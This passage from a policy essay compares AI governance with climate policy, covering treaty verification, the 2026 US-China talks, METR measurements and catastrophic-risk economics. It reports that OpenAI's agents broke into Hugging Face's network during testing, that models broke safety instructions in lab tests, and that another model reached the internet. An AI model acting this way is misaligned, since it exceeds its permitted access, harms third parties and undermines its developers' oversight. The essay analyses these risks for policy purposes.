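The comparison with banking also makes the plan look more workable than it is. Blacklisting works because banks almost everywhere need dollars, and no country can print its own substitute. Most countries can't make their own substitute for imported chips either, but China perhaps can. Trager is right that anyone can check whether a law exists, but it is much harder to find out whether officials enforce it, which is why the financial body sends assessors to interview regulators and banks. Trager suggests getting data from cloud companies and leading developers, which would help if those companies are willing or obliged to provide it.

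### Checking that other countries comply

Governments calculate most of their greenhouse gas emissions from records of the fuel they burn, and foreign experts review their methods. Outsiders can compare the results with trade statistics and satellite measurements. Measuring gases in the atmosphere provides another check. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than expected. A year later other researchers traced around half of the new emissions to eastern China without needing permission to enter a factory, and the emissions soon dropped.

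Dossier argues that an AI agreement with China would be unverifiable because AI progress doesn't give off a gas that satellites can observe, and because no inspector could check companies across such a large authoritarian country. This is partly right, since satellites and power records can find large data centres but can't show what the chips inside are doing. Scher and colleagues propose tracing chips from the factory and combining this with intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to establish whether the chips were training new models or running old ones, which would probably require continuous physical access until someone develops tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips. Rivals have agreed to intrusive checks before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at each other's missile bases under a 1987 treaty, although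 a missile is much easier to recognise than a training run.

The checks would also have to be more complete than those for carbon. An emissions inventory that misses 1% of a country's carbon dioxide is excellent, because the missing tonnes do about 1% of the harm. But if the world had 20 million chips as fast as an H100 and a register missed 1% of them, someone who gathered those 200,000 chips in one place could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours. The register doesn't have to be perfect, because that many chips would be hard to hide together, but it has to be combined with other ways of detecting a large secret site.

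Research bans would be even harder to check. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and examining approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden work.

### What governments have agreed so far

The AI summits resemble climate conferences but have much less legal and institutional backing. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Companies made their pledges at the next summit, in Seoul. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, and Perlo found the mood hostile to regulation. New Delhi hosted another summit in February 2026, and Geneva will host the next in June 2027.

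Perlo points out that countries at the first UN climate conference, in 1995, judged their earlier commitments inadequate, although strong scientific agreement was still years away. They could do this because a treaty already required them to meet and report. The AI summits have no such treaty behind them, so each host can change the summit's focus.

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Tam's *United States*, a legal guide for AI businesses, lists it among the government's voluntary safeguards. Days later the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* says the force is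 meant to ensure American leadership in the AI race and protect the public's interests, aims that will sometimes conflict.

The accord includes the main American developers, so it could help with the race among them, particularly if rivals see the auditors' findings. It does nothing about companies in China, and a signatory can drop its promises if it finds them too expensive.

The talks between Washington and Beijing are more significant, though they have produced little so far. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round in the United States in September 2026. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and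 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next round would take place by November, and officials later set it for 27 November.

The incident channel may be the most useful part. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an attack. A quick explanation would help, and it would not require either country to reveal how its models work.

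Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

That was a change of tone from September, when he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year and that it did not want to open up its technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA reports that he still opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders could agree on human control of weapons without allowing inspections, but a limit on AI training would require each country to open its data centres to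 the other.

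## What difference do speed and uncertainty make?

Governments might need years to agree on opening their data centres to one another, and AI could change greatly in that time. Climate negotiators have had decades, partly because warming is slow. Scientists can also estimate, at least roughly, how much danger warming poses.

### Warming, treaties and AI on one timescale

Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira calculated in 2014 that carbon dioxide causes its peak warming about ten years after it is emitted. The warming lasts for centuries. Total warming builds up slowly, currently by about a quarter of a degree per decade, and oceans and ice sheets take centuries to respond fully. *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* considers how warming could threaten civilisation over the next two to three centuries if the climate proves very sensitive.

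Climate diplomacy has been slow too. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* traces it back to the first World Climate Conference in 1979.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| First World Climate Conference to the Paris Agreement | 36 years |
| Adoption of the Kyoto Protocol to its entry into force | 7 years |
| One round of Paris pledges to the next | 5 years |
| Proposal of the EU AI Act to its main high-risk duties | 6 years 8 months |
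| Doubling in the length of software tasks that AI can complete | 4 to 7 months |

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from the evaluation group METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled almost six times in those 29 months, or about once every five months. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

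These figures have several limits. A model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable enough for most jobs. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

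Small differences in the doubling time also matter a lot. Over the five years between Paris pledges, a one-hour horizon that doubled every seven months would grow to about 380 hours, or a little over two months of full-time work. If it doubled every four months, it would grow to almost 33,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long.

Governments can agree on a treaty quickly. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. But they had two advantages that AI negotiators lack: a framework treaty on ozone was already in place, and chemical companies could sell substitutes.

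### Capability and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI can improve quickly and still change the economy slowly. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from electric motors only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines, retrained their workers and changed how they managed those workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5%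 of working hours.

The UN Panel considers AI adoption unprecedented, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Organisations can still be slow to adopt AI, because reorganising a hospital takes years longer than opening an account. Evidence from 2026 mostly supports slow adoption within firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%.

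How soon AI causes job losses and gradual disempowerment depends on how quickly people adopt it, which may give governments years to respond. An accident during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, depends on what a model can do, even if few people use it.

### Forecasts that are decades apart

Experts disagree widely about when AI will match people at most mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. In July, the median forecast on the site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly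 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

Part of the spread comes from different definitions. Under the institute's demanding standard, AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" for setting the standard too low. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science, which are weak evidence of whether AI can replace a professional.

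The forecasters also have different stakes and track records. Clark's company benefits when investors expect rapid progress. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A policy that works only if transformative AI arrives by 2030, or only if it doesn't arrive before 2050, is therefore risky.

### Why unlikely disasters can dominate a decision

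Martin Weitzman, whose rule for choosing between taxes and permits appeared earlier, argued that planning for the middle of the range can be a serious mistake when experts disagree this much.

Suppose a hazard does at least $1 billion of damage, and the chance that the damage exceeds x billion dollars is x^(−a). The exponent a measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. If a is 2, a disaster ten times as large is a hundredth as likely. If a is 1, it is a tenth as likely, so its greater size exactly makes up for its rarity. Expected damage is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability:

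expected damage = a / (a − 1), in billions of dollars, if a is greater than 1

If a is 1 or less, the expected damage is infinite. The table shows how much disasters of each size add to the expected damage, in billions of dollars.

| Size of disaster | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 0.18 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.018 | 2.3 | 21.6 |
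| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 0.0018 | 2.3 | 68.4 |
| All sizes | 2 | No limit | No limit |

When a is 2, a planner who ignores every disaster above $100 billion misses only 1% of the expected damage. When a is 1, each tenfold increase in the largest disaster the planner counts adds another $2.3 billion to the expected damage, without limit, so the estimate depends entirely on the cutoff the planner chooses.

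Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of more extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. One reason is feedback. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing amplified the warming, but warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat. If g is the strength of all the feedbacks together, the eventual warming is

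S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

This gives an S of 3°C when g is 0.6, 6°C when g is 0.8 and 12°C when g is 0.9, so a modest error in g produces a large error in S when g is close to 1.

Weitzman combined 22 studies and estimated roughly a 5% chance that climate sensitivity (S) is above 7°C and a 1% chance that it is above 10°C. He then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming could release from thawing soils, which might add 0.067 to the feedback factor (g). That addition raises the 7°C threshold to 11.5°C and the 10°C threshold to almost 23°C. Rounding down, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "most definitely not based on hard science".

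The roughness was part of his argument, because nobody has seen the planet warm by 10°C. Observations therefore can't establish how likely that is, and anyone estimating it honestly has to allow for extremes. He concluded that climate policy should resemble insurance against catastrophe more than an ordinary investment whose returns come later.

### Objections from Nordhaus and Pindyck

Real damage has a limit, since people can't lose more than everything they have. Weitzman's result has no limit because he measured welfare instead of dollars, with a standard formula in which each lost dollar hurts more as people get poorer:

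welfare = c^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

Here c is consumption and α is how risk-averse people are. If α is 2, cutting consumption from 1 to 0.01 lowers welfare from −1 to −100, and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

William Nordhaus, who proposed the climate club, thought this reasoning implied too much. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000, but no society behaves that way.

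Nordhaus also worked out how fat the tail has to be for Weitzman's result to hold. If the probability of very low consumption, c, is proportional to c^k, and α measures aversion to risk, expected welfare is finite as long as k + 2 − α is above zero. It is finite when α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but not when α is 3.5 and k is 1. Weitzman's result therefore needs either an extremely fat tail or extreme aversion to risk. Nordhaus found that neither the historical record of economic disasters nor the evidence from past climates was extreme enough, since ancient temperatures put an upper limit, though a high one, on how sensitive the climate can be. He added that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include policies, so it doesn't show whether spending more would reduce the risk. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, for example, their existence would be no reason to spend more.

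Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), also objected to treating any loss as infinitely bad. He showed that once the loss has a limit, a hazard with a thin tail can justify more spending than one with a fat tail. If damage in the example above can't exceed $10 trillion, the expected damage when a is 1 is about $10 billion. A 10% chance of $1 trillion in damage has no fat tail, but its expected damage is $100 billion.

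Weitzman had anticipated part of this. He kept his own totals finite by putting a very large value on the survival of civilisation, and accepted that the results depended heavily on that value. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technical details. The claim of infinite expected losses doesn't hold up, but a planner who ignores extreme outcomes should still have to show that they don't matter.

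Research has since lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming. The IPCC's 2021 range implied about a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 5°C of warming. Weitzman, drawing on earlier studies, had put that threshold at 7°C.

### Does the argument carry over to AI?

AI could have similar feedback. If each advance in AI produces g further advances by speeding up research, one advance leads to 1/(1 − g) advances in total, which is 2 when g is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. So the future speed of AI progress may well have a fat tail. But climate scientists can estimate their g from satellite data and ancient ice, while nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, and faster progress would not necessarily mean more harm.

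Estimates of the harm rest largely on expert judgement. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5 to 10%, depending on the question. The economist Charles Jones notes that the mean was above 10%. A few very worried people can pull the mean far above the median. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The "tail" in this example is one person's opinion, which more data about the world might not change.

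Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe shouldn't guide policy at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to draw on and no precise model of them. They compare AI catastrophe to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always close to either zero or one, and further measurements showed that the asteroid would miss.

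Weitzman's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, because he treated a lack of experience as a reason to give extreme outcomes more weight. But the benefits of AI are uncertain too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that everyone alive will die within decades without some great medical advance, and that superintelligence might provide one. If a tiny chance of disaster can justify any sacrifice, so can a tiny chance of ending disease, and the calculation gives no answer. Climate policy largely avoids this problem, since burning more coal offers no comparable chance of an extreme benefit.

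Shulman and Thornley make a simpler argument, which doesn't depend on infinite losses, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies a serious effort to prevent disasters, without the longtermist view that the far future matters above almost everything else. Suppose AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans, and the government values preventing one death at $10 million. The expected loss is $3.4 trillion, which would justify very expensive precautions. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss falls to $3.4 billion and would justify only modest ones. How much to spend therefore still depends on a probability that nobody can measure well.

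The law professors Jonathan Wiener and Arden Rowell compare governing AI with climate policy in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025). Wiener's earlier article, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), offers a way to decide when precaution makes sense without a reliable probability. He argued that the best reason to act early is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty alone. Societies tolerate uncertain new products because they can learn from early failures what to fix, but they can't do that with a disaster that leaves no second chance. By this standard, a model that might escape its developer's control needs a good deal more advance regulation than a faulty customer-service model, which needs little. Wiener also warned that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

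### What can be undone?

How long governments can safely wait also depends on whether they can reverse their mistakes. Energy policymakers have long dealt with lock-in, because power plants last for decades. Suppose coal power costs $70 a megawatt-hour, of which $40 pays for building the plant and $30 for running it. A clean alternative at $50 is cheaper than power from a new coal plant. Once the coal plant exists, though, its owner has already spent the construction money, so the alternative has to cost less than $30 to compete.

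In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's existing power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if used for their normal lifetimes. That was more than the world could emit and still have a reasonable chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming. This lock-in is strong, but governments and markets can break it. Resources describes how shale gas, wind, solar and batteries have changed American energy within 20 years. Coal's share of US electricity fell from about half in 2005 to about a sixth in 2023, although many coal plants could have run longer.

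AI creates some commitments that are easier to undo than a coal plant, and one that is much harder.

| Commitment | How long it lasts | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | Centuries | Only by removing it, at great cost |
| A coal plant | About 40 years | Yes, if someone bears the loss |
| AI chips in a data centre | Around five years | Yes, by switching them off or using them for something else |
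| Dependence on AI at work | Grows with use | Slowly, if people still have the skills |
| Published model weights | Indefinitely | No |

A data centre's buildings and grid connection last longer than its chips, but they can serve other kinds of computing. Its owners will still resist restrictions as long as they have debts to repay.

Dependence takes longer to reverse. A firm that has stopped training junior accountants can't replace its AI system with people in a month. The UN Panel adds that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. Open-weight models help with this because the developer can't cut off access, but that also means nobody can recall a dangerous one.

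Policies themselves are easy to reverse. *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* stresses that major emitters have already abandoned climate policies and will probably do so again. A legislature can also repeal an unnecessary AI rule, but repeal won't bring back a company that the rule put out of business.

### When clear evidence comes too late

The UN Panel describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but AI changes so fast that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it. The Panel calls the problem serious but not insurmountable. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising" (United Nations, 2026). The International AI Safety Report describes the opposite risk, that measures taken before the evidence is clear may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary.

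The events of 2026 support the Panel only in part. Laboratory tests had already found models breaking safety instructions, but OpenAI overhauled its security only after a real break-in at Hugging Face. The evidence did not come too late that time, because the damage was limited and OpenAI could still repair its systems. But OpenAI had not fixed every weakness, since another of its models reached the internet through a configuration error two months later. Small accidents give useful warnings if they happen before large ones, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

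Governments can act on weak evidence when a precaution costs little compared with the harm it would prevent. A precaution that costs $2 billion and would prevent $400 billion of harm is worth taking if the chance of that harm is above 0.5%. An expert who puts the chance at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% will disagree about whether to take it. If the precaution costs $200 million, the chance only has to be above 0.05%, so both should support it.

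### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover when something goes wrong. They recommend accident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical staff in government, and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. These measures would be useful whether AI turns out to be dangerous in itself or only when people misuse it.

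They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences for developers, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They make three main objections:

1. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher.
2. If many businesses rely on the same few models, one flaw can affect all of them, as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.
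3. Defenders would lose access to good tools, while determined attackers could train their own.

They would also place most defences away from the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a shop's request from a thief's, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it.

Some events in 2026 fit their argument. OpenAI's agents found the flaw in Brotli, and its maintainers fixed it for everyone. The American order to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models shows how a drastic measure can misfire, because the company had to switch the models off for Americans as well.

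Other events fit less well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system important responsibilities only after it has behaved well in less important ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early and its developer would redesign it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such responsibilities because they were still in testing, the stage that is supposed to catch the problem. Better security at Hugging Face, which a resilience policy recommends, would have helped, but so would stricter rules for the company running the test.

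One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions is also in doubt. They expected that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could object, as they did to an earlier experiment, that people often give to charity willingly. The result still makes it harder to assume that human persuaders are close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

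Their advice is weakest on open models. They suggest that governments cautiously promote open releases to encourage competition, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than expected. A government that changes course can stop future releases, but it can't withdraw models that developers have already published. Their own preference for policies that do no harm if their assumptions are wrong would favour testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities before anyone publishes the weights.
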